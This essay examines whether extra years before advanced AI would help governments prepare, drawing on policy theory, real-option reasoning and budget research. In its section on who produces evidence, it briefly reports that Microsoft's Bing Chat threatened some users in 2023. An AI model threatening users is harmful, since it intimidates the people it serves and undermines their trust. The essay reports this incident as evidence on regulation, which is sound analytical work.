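# Whether More Years Before Advanced AI Would Leave Governments Better Prepared

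## What would it mean for governments to be ready for advanced AI?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, agencies that test AI systems, and agreements with one another. Governments designed most of these in the last few years, for the AI systems that existed then. Several companies are now trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. A timeline is a forecast of how many years remain before advanced AI arrives. Governance readiness means having the legal authority, technical capacity, information, rehearsed procedures and international arrangements to manage the AI that exists at a given date.

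People who expect advanced AI late often feel safer than those who expect it soon, partly because they expect institutions to mature by then. In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will remake society quickly, puts the transformative effects decades away and judges that preparation for catastrophic risks still needs work but is on track. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a far more alarming picture of the future, shares the premise, arguing in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. By contrast, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists the feeling that plenty of time remains to prepare among the illusions that lead people to set the problem aside.

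Some evidence links the expectation of slow AI progress with trust in society's response. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of debate in 2023 between eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven worried about it. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics expected AI to take longer to pull far ahead of humans in every domain, and they had more confidence that society would respond adequately to the danger. A study of 22 hand-picked participants can't settle whether one of these beliefs produces the other.

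The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have meanwhile changed. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years, and people who held one argued for starting preparations immediately because they could take that long. Now a timeline of that length reassures people. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes an expert who expects the full automation of remote work in about twenty years as a good example of someone with long timelines.

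### Five parts of readiness

An outsider can look for evidence of each part of readiness. Legal authority is the power to make a developer do things it would rather not do, such as hand over a model for testing, repair a fault or hold back a release. The evidence for it is a statute already in force that lets a named agency give such orders without returning to the legislature. Bills, strategies and voluntary pledges don't qualify. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how to govern AI under uncertainty, argues that these powers should also be flexible, because nobody can yet list the problems officials will have to handle.

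Technical capacity consists of the staff, computing power, model access and test methods that a government needs to judge an AI system for itself. A government has this capacity if its team has tested a recent frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and found something that the developer hadn't told it. Many regulators are far from able to do this. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, describe agencies that lack the expertise to audit opaque models. Funding is one rough indicator of capacity, and Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much as its American counterpart, according to Bullock (2026). An agency's name is a worse indicator. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the American government has renamed its AI testing centre twice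 but left it inside the Commerce Department.

The third part is information from developers. Bullock puts it first among the things to build early, through reporting requirements, transparency mandates and whistleblower protection. One test is whether officials learn of a dangerous capability or serious incident from a report the developer is legally required to make or from the newspapers. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. These policies describe what a company intends to do, but an official deciding about a particular model also needs to know what that model can do.

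Rehearsed procedures set out who decides, who calls whom and who may order a system offline in the first hours and days of an emergency, and officials have practised them. The evidence for them is a dated exercise involving the people who would take those decisions, with a list of what went wrong and what they changed afterwards. Rehearsal is easy to neglect because an unpractised plan looks as good on paper as a practised one, and Bullock's own list leaves it out.

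International arrangements let governments warn one another, share test results and check one another's promises. For the purpose of readiness, they exist once one government has sent another a finding about a specific model through a working channel, or once somebody has verified a commitment. Governments sign them much earlier. At Seoul in 2024, Germany committed to support the development of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council formally decided to found a German one (LawAI, 2026). If lead time runs from a political decision to act until the resulting institution works in practice, Germany's began only with that decision. Winter and Bullock expect such lead times to last years, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers are all slow.

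Strength in one of the five parts doesn't make up for weakness in another. An agency with the power to stop a release needs testers to tell it which release to stop, and without that legal power even an excellent test team can do little more than publish its concerns. A country may therefore improve in four parts and still be unprepared because of the fifth.

There is no agreed measure of adequate AI governance. Bank supervisors use capital ratios, which an auditor can check, to judge whether banks are safe, but AI regulators have no equivalent. The available indices mostly count laws, strategies and institutions. Oxford Insights, for example, scores 195 governments on about forty indicators, but these are preconditions for governing well, and a high score doesn't establish that anyone is safer. A measure is lacking because success would consist largely of accidents that never happen, and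 because governments disagree about what they want from AI. For now, any claim that a government is "more ready" than it was three years ago is a judgement based on separate signs.

### The level of readiness and the gap

Even with a perfect measure, a second difficulty would remain, because readiness can rise every year while governments fall further behind. Suppose that officials can test for 6 dangerous abilities of AI models and learn to test for 4 more each year, while frontier models start with 10 such abilities and that number doubles every two years.

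| Year | Abilities officials can test for | Abilities frontier models have | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | 22 | 40 | 18 |
| 6 | 30 | 80 | 50 |

After six years, the officials are five times as capable as they were, but the gap is more than twelve times as wide. The warning signs may also come late. Between year 0 and year 2, the share of abilities that officials can test for rises from 60% to 70%, so a minister could report progress in good faith just as the number of abilities officials cannot test for starts to grow.

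Delay can still help. Suppose advanced AI arrives when models have 80 of these abilities. On the path above, that happens in year 6, with a gap of 50. If the number of abilities doubled every four years instead, it would happen in year 12. Officials adding 4 tests a year would have 54 by then, leaving a gap of 26. The value of a later arrival depends on the gap on the day of arrival, and slower progress can shrink that gap even though it is still widening at the time. This generously assumes that officials keep adding 4 tests a year through a long quiet period.

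### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, distinguishes it from the ordinary delay between an invention and its regulation. Some delay is deliberate, because regulators wait to see whether a technology survives and what it does, and they try not to stifle it early. The delay becomes a problem when it is unreasonably long. Traditional rulemaking makes that likely, since agencies may spend months or years on a draft before they invite public comment, and they want the finished rule to last. Companies can also exploit the delay. Some grow so fast in a legal grey area that their customers become a lobby against any ban. Margan notes that this strategy is old but is now called "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick,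 the former head of Uber, who used it extensively.

AI's uses and capabilities can change while officials are still writing rules for it. Currie and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that poses little risk but becomes a high-risk system once people use it for mental health advice, even though the model hasn't changed. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies in which the capabilities of the leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, capabilities grow eightfold in a year, and a rule that took two years to make would apply to models 64 times as capable as those its drafters had studied.

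The burden on governments need not grow by the same factor. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, officials have more time than the capability curves suggest, at least for harms that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses. The argument is weaker for a model that could help a single user mount a serious attack, because that harm doesn't depend on organisations changing how they work.

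David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that regulators would face even if they could write rules quickly. Early in a technology's life, governments could steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and it is hard to change. Extra years therefore bring more knowledge of the harm but also make the technology more entrenched.

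Acting early has also failed in the past. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* raises a similar worry about the European Union's AI Act, that rules made too soon may commit institutions to a course that AI doesn't follow. Winter and Bullock suggest holding back on detailed rules while building up staff, information and powers, which stay useful however the technology develops. This eases the first half of the dilemma more than the second, because well-informed officials will still face an entrenched industry if they wait long enough to act.

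### Three hypotheses about time

How much a later arrival would help depends on what makes readiness grow, and there are three broad answers.

One hypothesis is that readiness grows steadily with time, as officials learn, budgets rise and experts move into government. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, leans toward this view. It expects that if AI research is automated in 2027, there will be no binding international agreements on transformative AI, whereas by 2035 governments would have had time to get used to AI and would probably be better equipped to adopt it. Evidence for this hypothesis would include steady gains in powers, staff and testing during uneventful years, or greater readiness today among governments that started earlier, regardless of the crises they faced.

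A second answer is that governments become better prepared only after shocks. A shock may be a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. It may also be a capability shock, which is a public demonstration that AI can do something officials had not expected yet, whether or not harm follows. The evidence for this view would be long periods of little change interrupted by bursts of lawmaking and hiring soon after such events, with little sign that the length of the preceding warning made any difference.

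On the third view, capacity builds up over time but is used only after a shock. Experts draft bills, researchers develop tests and civil servants make plans, but this work goes unused until there is a policy window, a short period when a major change of policy is politically possible. This view can be tested by comparing governments that met the same shock with different amounts of preparation. If the prepared governments acted faster and chose better measures, and those measures had already been drafted, then the years before the shock were useful.

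The answer makes a large difference in the invented example. The example assumes that a shock on its own would add 20 tests to the original 6, and that on the third view it releases whatever officials have built up by then. The table shows how many abilities officials can actually test for when advanced AI arrives.

| What makes readiness grow | Year 6, no shock | Year 6, after a shock | Year 12, no shock | Year 12, after a shock |
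|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 30 | 30 | 54 | 54 |
| Shocks only | 6 | 26 | 6 | 26 |
| Time, released by a shock | 6 | 30 | 6 | 54 |

Six more years add 24 tests in the first row and none in the second. In the third, they add 24 if a shock comes before advanced AI, and none otherwise.

Real cases are harder to sort than the rows suggest. More years bring more chances for a shock, so even if readiness rose only after shocks, it would still tend to be higher after thirty years than after ten. The total change over a long period therefore can't distinguish the first two hypotheses, and the dates of individual changes matter more. Governments can also lose readiness in quiet years, as experts leave, budgets shrink or a new government drops its predecessor's programme. Such losses would count against the first hypothesis, and also against the third if they included the drafts, the test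 methods and the people who know how to use them.

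## Why might extra years help, and why might they be wasted?

A government that meets advanced AI in 2035 instead of 2027 has eight more years to pass laws, hire testers and negotiate with other governments, but it may also put these things off. How much the extra time helps depends on what officials, companies and voters are likely to do with it.

### More warning and a slower last stage

Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle advanced AI, argues in detail that institutions would benefit if it arrived later. Besides its scenarios for 2027 and 2035, the group considers one in which AI research is fully automated as late as the end of 2045. By then AI would be a routine part of the economy, and the people who study its risks would have had two more decades to work out what to do.

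The argument that extra years would help rests on four claims. Officials who see a problem coming for longer are more likely to have an answer ready. Researchers would gain eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as cybersecurity and mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to good results). Ministries could adopt AI tools that help them make better decisions. And the last stage, in which automated research carries AI far beyond its starting point, would probably go more slowly, giving governments longer to react.

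Forethought gives two reasons to expect a slower last stage if advanced AI arrives late. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Forethought expects the fastest of these routes to be automated earliest, so a late transition is more likely to depend on chip production, which is slow to expand. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, that would both delay advanced AI and slow what follows. This reasoning applies only to delays caused by technical difficulty. If advanced AI came late because a war had cut off the supply of chips, nobody could infer much from the delay about the speed of the last stage.

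Forethought says it is unsure of its conclusions, and it lists ways extra years could make governing harder. AI-generated misinformation could make it harder to agree on policy, and safety researchers, many of whom now work with the leading companies, would probably lose influence as the field grew or moved to China. Two contributors gave numerical estimates of how well the future would go under each arrival date, but they concluded that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed the ranking. Those estimates cover far more than governance, and the note has no separate estimate of how ready governments would be.

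The claim about ministries adopting AI tools is the easiest of the four to check, because governments have already had several years to adopt them.

### Can governments change fast enough to use the time?

Officials have more time if, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, the pace of AI's effects depends mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. The researchers also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they object to treating existing institutions as fixed, and they want serious reform of those that society relies on for stability. Their example is medicine, where clinical trials may limit what AI can do for patients, however many drugs it discovers. They think the useful question is then how to make trials faster.

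Governments are slow to change. Officials can keep pace if the firms they oversee change just as slowly, but they fall behind if firms change faster, even when AI spreads gradually.

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, another Forethought publication, Vaintrob (2025) expects firms to change faster than governments. Private job advertisements in the United States were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would do most of the regulating had little experience with AI. More years don't remove the causes of this gap, which are mostly old ones, such as scarce technical staff, awkward procurement, ageing computer systems and careers in which a failed experiment hurts more than a successful one helps.

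More recent figures are mixed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 American agencies in 2025, five times the number in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions explain some of the increase, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Gallup finds that federal and state employees have rapidly adopted AI tools over two years, though they still trail the leading private industries. So governments can adopt AI without a crisis, which supports Forethought's view.

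The Brookings evidence is worse on the federal government's ability to govern AI than on its use of AI. Agencies must document how they manage the risks of their high-impact systems, but the documentation was incomplete for more than 85% of those in operation. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies gave details. This bears on Vaintrob's warning that relying on AI may weaken a government's oversight of the companies that supply it. Federal advertisements for technical jobs that mentioned AI rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024. Hiring then fell, and from the start of 2025 the government advertised only 160 full-time posts requiring AI expertise. Many of its AI specialists were also recent hires, who were among the easiest employees to dismiss when it cut its workforce.

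Budgeting also adds delay, because American agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. By then, at the doubling rate McGuire cites, the best models will be about 23 times as capable as they were when planning started. An agency could go through this cycle eight times between 2027 and 2035 and be out of date each time. Flexible funds would help more than additional cycles. The Technology Modernization Fund, for example, has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, although critics complain about how much paperwork its applications require.

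### Decades of practice in other industries

The history of other dangerous industries is another reason to want more time. American nuclear regulators calculate the probability of accidents that would damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators require studies of a medicine's effects on health measures chosen in advance. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that AI has nothing comparable and that reaching that level could take decades, as it did in those industries. AI may need even longer, because a nuclear assessment covers a short list of ways to release radioactivity, while AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do.

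The risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon shows how much work remains. Officials would want to know which steps a model makes easier, for which weapons and for what kind of attacker. They would also want to know how to recognise a model that poses this risk, and how to stop people from stealing it or removing its safeguards. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no incidents to study and no models that clearly posed the danger. He thought well-grounded answers might be impossible to get until such models existed.

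The comparison with nuclear power and medicine is weaker before a dangerous AI ability appears, because engineers and doctors learned from working reactors and from patients who had taken the drugs. A year's delay at that stage gives officials time to prepare in general, but they may learn much more about the particular danger from a year's delay afterwards, when they can study the model.

Karnofsky rejects waiting until AI's risks are well understood, whether by halting AI or by holding off on regulation. He prefers to start with rough rules and keep revising them. His model is companies' if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain protections if an AI system shows a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI labelled its first version "Beta", and Anthropic rewrote its own after trying it out. Governments find such revision harder because each amendment to a law starts a new political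 fight, perhaps with a different balance of power. Karnofsky therefore suggests that legislators require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He discloses a conflict of interest relevant to this recommendation, since he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The value of deciding later

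Some people want governments to wait on purpose. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that may build a factory but doesn't have to can wait to see how the market develops, and this freedom is worth money. Rinehart argues that a regulator can likewise act now or keep its authority in reserve, and that a new law uses up some of that freedom. A law that does more good than harm can still be worth postponing if better information is coming and the regulator will still be able to act on it.

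In a hypothetical example, a legislature is considering a licensing law for a new AI product that is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. The law is worth 100 points to society if the product is dangerous, but society loses 60 points of benefits if the product is harmless. Passing the law now is worth 20 points on average (half of 100 minus half of 60), so it looks like a good idea.

Now suppose the legislature can wait two years and then learn whether the product is dangerous. The delay reduces the law's effects, good or bad, by a fifth. If the product is dangerous, the legislature passes the law and gains 80 points, and if it is harmless, the legislature passes no law and loses nothing. Waiting therefore gains 40 points on average, twice as much as acting at once, and the extra 20 points are the option value.

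The result depends on what happens during the two years.

| Choice | What happens in the two years | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now | Makes no difference | 20 |
| Wait | The truth comes out and the law can still pass | 40 |
| Wait | Nobody learns anything new, and the law passes anyway | 16 |
| Wait | The truth comes out, but the law has only a one-in-four chance of passing | 10 |

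The last row is a numerical example of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Waiting is the worse choice here if the chance of passing the law later is below one half.

AI already seems to be becoming established in places where removing it would be painful. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that it is rapidly becoming integral to how critical infrastructure in the United States functions, and that adoption is moving faster than safeguards. Climate policy involves a similar choice between acting early and waiting to learn more, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries while knowledge of the damage improves. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), studies with realistic numbers usually find that the irreversibility outweighs the value of better information, which favours an early carbon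 tax.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model that helps to explain the disagreement. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Society learns about the dangers partly by using the technology and partly by letting time pass, and the firm may gain from risks that others bear. A regulator who wants protection against the worst case does best to cap growth in each period and revise the cap as evidence comes in. Restraining the technology in this way preserves society's option to stop later. Rinehart would instead restrain the regulator while the technology continues to spread, which in this model loses that option.

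Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for the possibility that slower growth leaves time to build institutions, and they assume that harms are harder to fix at larger scale. Their model can't show whether real governments would use that time, because they assume a regulator that can set and enforce a cap.

### A learning period that kept growing

An option is worth something only if its owner could use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a business paper, stresses that a delay counts as a real option for a firm only when the firm has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses and a genuine decision to make at the end.

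American spaceflight shows how a government's right to regulate later can keep being postponed. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft during an eight-year "learning period", so that companies could develop without burdensome oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), Congress has since extended the period several times, most recently to January 2028, making it 23 years long. In 2023 the FAA considered itself and the industry ready for the period to end, but the main industry groups asked for more time to mature and agree on voluntary standards, and Congress granted it.

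Waiting did little visible harm in this case. By May 2025 companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people aboard, and no passenger had died, though a test flight in 2014 killed a crew member. The law would have let the FAA write rules in response to that accident, but the FAA wrote none, and the accident investigators hadn't recommended any. But there are few of these passengers, and they sign a document that explains the risk, whereas people whose water supply or bank depends on AI haven't agreed to any risk.

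Advocates of waiting to regulate AI have cited this law. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Thierer proposed a similar learning period for AI, citing the 2004 act and a 1998 ban on certain internet taxes as precedents. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, so neither precedent ended on its original date. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) describes a 2025 proposal before Congress that would have stopped American states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years.

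Rinehart responds to people who fear waiting by arguing that governments already have tools. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. These tools limit the losses from waiting when a company cheats its users or its product injures them. They help less with a model that is dangerous before anyone has bought it, because most of them apply only after a sale or an injury.

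### Who produces the evidence?

Rinehart's argument also depends on the premise that waiting brings better information, which may be its weakest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the companies facing regulation hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published the cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

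Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern the procedures developers follow, such as registering models or reporting incidents. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the process rule produces the missing information. In the licensing example, suppose the truth comes out only half the time if the legislature just waits. Waiting is then worth 28 points, the average of 40 and 16. A reporting law that made sure the truth came out would raise this to 37, after deducting 3 points for the law itself. The reporting law wouldn't prevent entrenchment, though. If the legislature had only a one-in-four chance of passing the licensing law later, the value would fall to 7.

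Rinehart's view is therefore closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it seems. A legislature can leave the main decision open while still requiring information. Few had done so when Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025. The European Union had fully met nine of fifteen goals that would produce evidence, and Britain had met one, by setting up an AI institute.

### Rivalry, lobbying and stale rules

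Pessimists point out that governments know about many useful measures but don't adopt them, because a powerful company would lose money, a rival country might pull ahead, or an official would take the blame for a failure. If these incentives stay the same, they argue, governments won't adopt the measures even with more time, while opponents will have longer to organise and existing rules will become outdated.

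Many of the reasons to think extra years might be wasted come from the Centre for Future Generations, though it also believes that governments could still build the capacity they need. The United States and China compete over AI, and neither can easily check what the other is doing. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless model or a military one, so a government that held back would have to trust its rival. Large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions to win concessions. The Centre suspects that serious international cooperation may be possible only after serious incidents.

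Companies can also influence regulators through the information they provide. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on American AI policy, describes "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of complicated material. Agencies with few experts are especially vulnerable. Vaintrob expects the problem to grow, since companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and use AI to do it. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that society has lost its ability to absorb new technologies consistently, citing social media and engineered junk food among other examples. These cases show that institutions can fail to adapt, but not that they have become worse at adapting.

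Extra years also mean that existing laws will be older when advanced AI arrives. The European Union took more than three years to adopt its AI Act, in 2024, and the Centre expects the act to be difficult to amend. If advanced AI arrives in 2035, Europe will face it with eleven-year-old rules unless legislators keep revising them.

The pessimistic case makes the doubtful assumption that incentives will stay the same. Casper and colleagues describe how industries delayed meaningful regulation until long after it was needed by spreading doubt about the dangers of tobacco, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. The delay harmed the public, but those industries did not escape regulation permanently. Companies also sometimes want rules. Rinehart notes that Meta supports a federal law on children's use of apps, probably because one national law would be cheaper and more predictable than many state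 laws and lawsuits. As states pass more AI laws, AI companies could come to want a federal one for the same reason, though they would lobby for a mild version.

Forethought expects extra warning to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, especially catastrophes such as pandemics and great-power wars. It expects warning to help less with concentration of power, since some people would gain from it, and warning them doesn't make them want to prevent it.

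Some parts of readiness provoke more opposition than others. Training testers and rehearsing an emergency cost money but threaten few people, so a government could make progress on them even in uneventful years if it protected the staff and the budget. The power to block an AI release threatens a company's income, and a treaty limits what a country may do. Progress on these probably depends less on the number of years than on whether something happens in that time to weaken the opposition.

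## What makes policy change after long periods of inaction?

Governments sometimes leave a problem alone for decades and then pass a major law within months, partly because attention is scarce. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the observation that governments face far more problems than they have the time or money to solve. Many problems therefore never reach the agenda, the short list that officials are seriously working on, and some that reach it never lead to a law. Political scientists have three well-known theories of how a problem gets past these obstacles, and the theories differ on what role the years of inaction play.

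### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the multiple streams framework in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He built on an older "garbage can" model of how organisations decide. The extracts in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* show that, in this model, people often begin with a solution they like, perhaps because it would enlarge their department, and wait for a problem it might fit.

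Kingdon describes three streams of activity that mostly develop separately. In the problem stream, officials come to believe that some condition needs action because of statistics, reports on existing programmes and sudden events. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, planners and interest groups work out proposals. They suggest an idea, draft a bill, amend it after criticism and propose it again. Kingdon calls this process "softening up", and it often takes years. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

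Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises Kingdon's account, in which a policy window opens when the three streams meet. A new problem, a new government or a change in the national mood can open a window, sometimes on a predictable date. It closes when people believe the problem has been fixed, when the crisis passes, when a key official leaves or when nobody can agree on one proposal.

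Public attention can shift in a day, but a workable proposal takes years, so officials who start drafting after a crisis usually finish too late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that a dramatic shift in attention leads to dramatic change only if policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem. Most opportunities for policy change pass unused, so Kingdon's successful advocates, whom he calls policy entrepreneurs, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

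The blogger gabsherm gives a recent example in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. A federal commission published more than 80 cybersecurity recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, a 2020 breach of American government and company networks. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Even with a text to work from, Congress took more than a year after the hack became public to pass the law. However, gabsherm advocates advance preparation and chose this case, which doesn't show how many other commissions' recommendations were never used.

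### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" but used it loosely, to mean a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. With a definition that broad, a historian could find a focusing event behind almost any law.

Thomas Birkland narrowed the term "focusing event" so that he could test it. Under his definition, as reported in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden and relatively rare, it must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to settle on an explanation in private. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

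Birkland's *After Disaster* compares what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using congressional hearings and news coverage to track attention. Because it starts from the disasters instead of the laws, its sample includes disasters that didn't lead to new laws.

The size of a disaster explained only part of the difference. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers argued for research and better building standards. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims. After nuclear accidents, two organised camps disagreed about what the accident proved. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

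Later research by DeLeo and colleagues finds that an event has more influence if it seems unforeseeable, if the damage is severe or widespread, and if people's explanation of its cause points to a particular remedy. Existing agencies and laws also make a difference. A single event rarely opens a window for policy change by itself. More often, a government acts after going through several similar events or watching its neighbours do so.

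The definition leaves out crises like COVID-19, which was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts and wasn't confined to one place. DeLeo and colleagues compared the pandemic with earlier outbreaks since 1995 by counting mentions in the *New York Times* and in the record of congressional proceedings. COVID-19 profoundly affected both, but by early 2021, after more than two million deaths, it had not yet led to robust learning that governments could apply to similar threats. Some harms from AI, such as a slow loss of jobs, would look more like a pandemic than an oil spill. Officials would learn of them through statistics that worsen over months or years, and there might be no single day when everyone noticed.

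### Baumgartner and Jones on stability and bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory, named after a term from evolutionary biology, to explain both the long periods of stability and the sudden changes in policy. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace both patterns to limited attention. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists in agencies, legislative committees and interest groups. The president and Congress as a whole can handle only a few issues at a time.

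Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for cases where one interest dominates a specialist community. A simple, attractive idea usually protects the monopoly. Civilian nuclear power had one while most people associated it with economic progress and expert knowledge. Inside a monopoly, pressure for change meets negative feedback, which is resistance that brings policy back to where it was, as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature.

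The monopoly can break down when people start to see the issue differently. Newcomers get involved, their involvement attracts press coverage, and the coverage draws in more newcomers. Through this feedback, a modest change in circumstances can produce a large change in policy. Attention later fades, but the new agencies and rules remain as the new status quo.

Federal crime policy in the United States followed this course. The national government played a modest part in it until the late 1960s, when press coverage of crime, public concern and congressional hearings rose together as riots broke out across American cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972, after adjusting for inflation. Baumgartner and colleagues can't say which of the three trends came first, because each reinforced the others.

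Policy can change suddenly without a disaster. The researchers compare policy to a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. Most grains do nothing, but occasionally one sets off a landslide, which is caused by the slow build-up before it. If this is right, someone who credits the final event with a change in policy may overlook years of growing pressure.

### What budgets reveal

Individual histories like that of crime policy can't show how common such bursts are, so researchers turned to public budgets, which record thousands of decisions in the same unit. They calculate the percentage change in each spending category from year to year and look at how those changes are distributed.

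If officials adjusted each budget in proportion to many small, unrelated pieces of news, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no enormous ones. If officials instead ignored most news and then overcorrected, the distribution would have a tall centre (years with almost no change), few moderate changes, and fat tails (occasional huge rises or cuts).

Kurtosis is a number that helps researchers tell these shapes apart. To calculate it, they raise each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, take the mean, and divide by the square of the variance. Because of the fourth power, rare, large changes count far more than small ones. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

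Consider two invented agencies over eighteen years, with as many rises as cuts of each size.

| Agency | Years with no change | Years with a 2% change | Years with a 4% change | Years with a 6% change | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Bursting | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The budgets have the same variance, so by that measure they are equally changeable. Their kurtosis differs because the agency with the bursts made all its changes in two years.

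Real budgets look more like the second agency's. Baumgartner and colleagues examined inflation-adjusted American federal spending in sixty categories from 1947 to 2003. They found that the distribution of spending changes had a very high central peak, with fewer moderate changes and far more extreme ones than a bell curve would have.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in other countries. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) covers yearly budget changes in several European and North American democracies. They found the tall centre and fat tails under both presidential and parliamentary governments. They concluded that the changes follow a power function, in which the share of changes above a given size shrinks by a constant factor whenever that size doubles. Very large changes are rare under such a function, but far more common than under a bell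 curve.

The claim to have found a "law" has since weakened. Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 paper by Fatke, Breunig and Jones, two of whom had worked on the 2009 study. They caution that the usual test for a power function, looking for a straight line when the data are plotted on logarithmic scales, can mislead. A distribution can have fat tails without following a power function, so the finding of fat tails doesn't depend on this test.

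Fat tails alone don't prove that governments react in bursts, however, because pooling calm and volatile programmes can also produce them. If every programme's changes follow a bell curve, but half the programmes have a standard deviation of 1% and half have one of 5%, the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 5.6. Governments may also be responding in proportion to events, such as wars and recessions, that themselves come in bursts.

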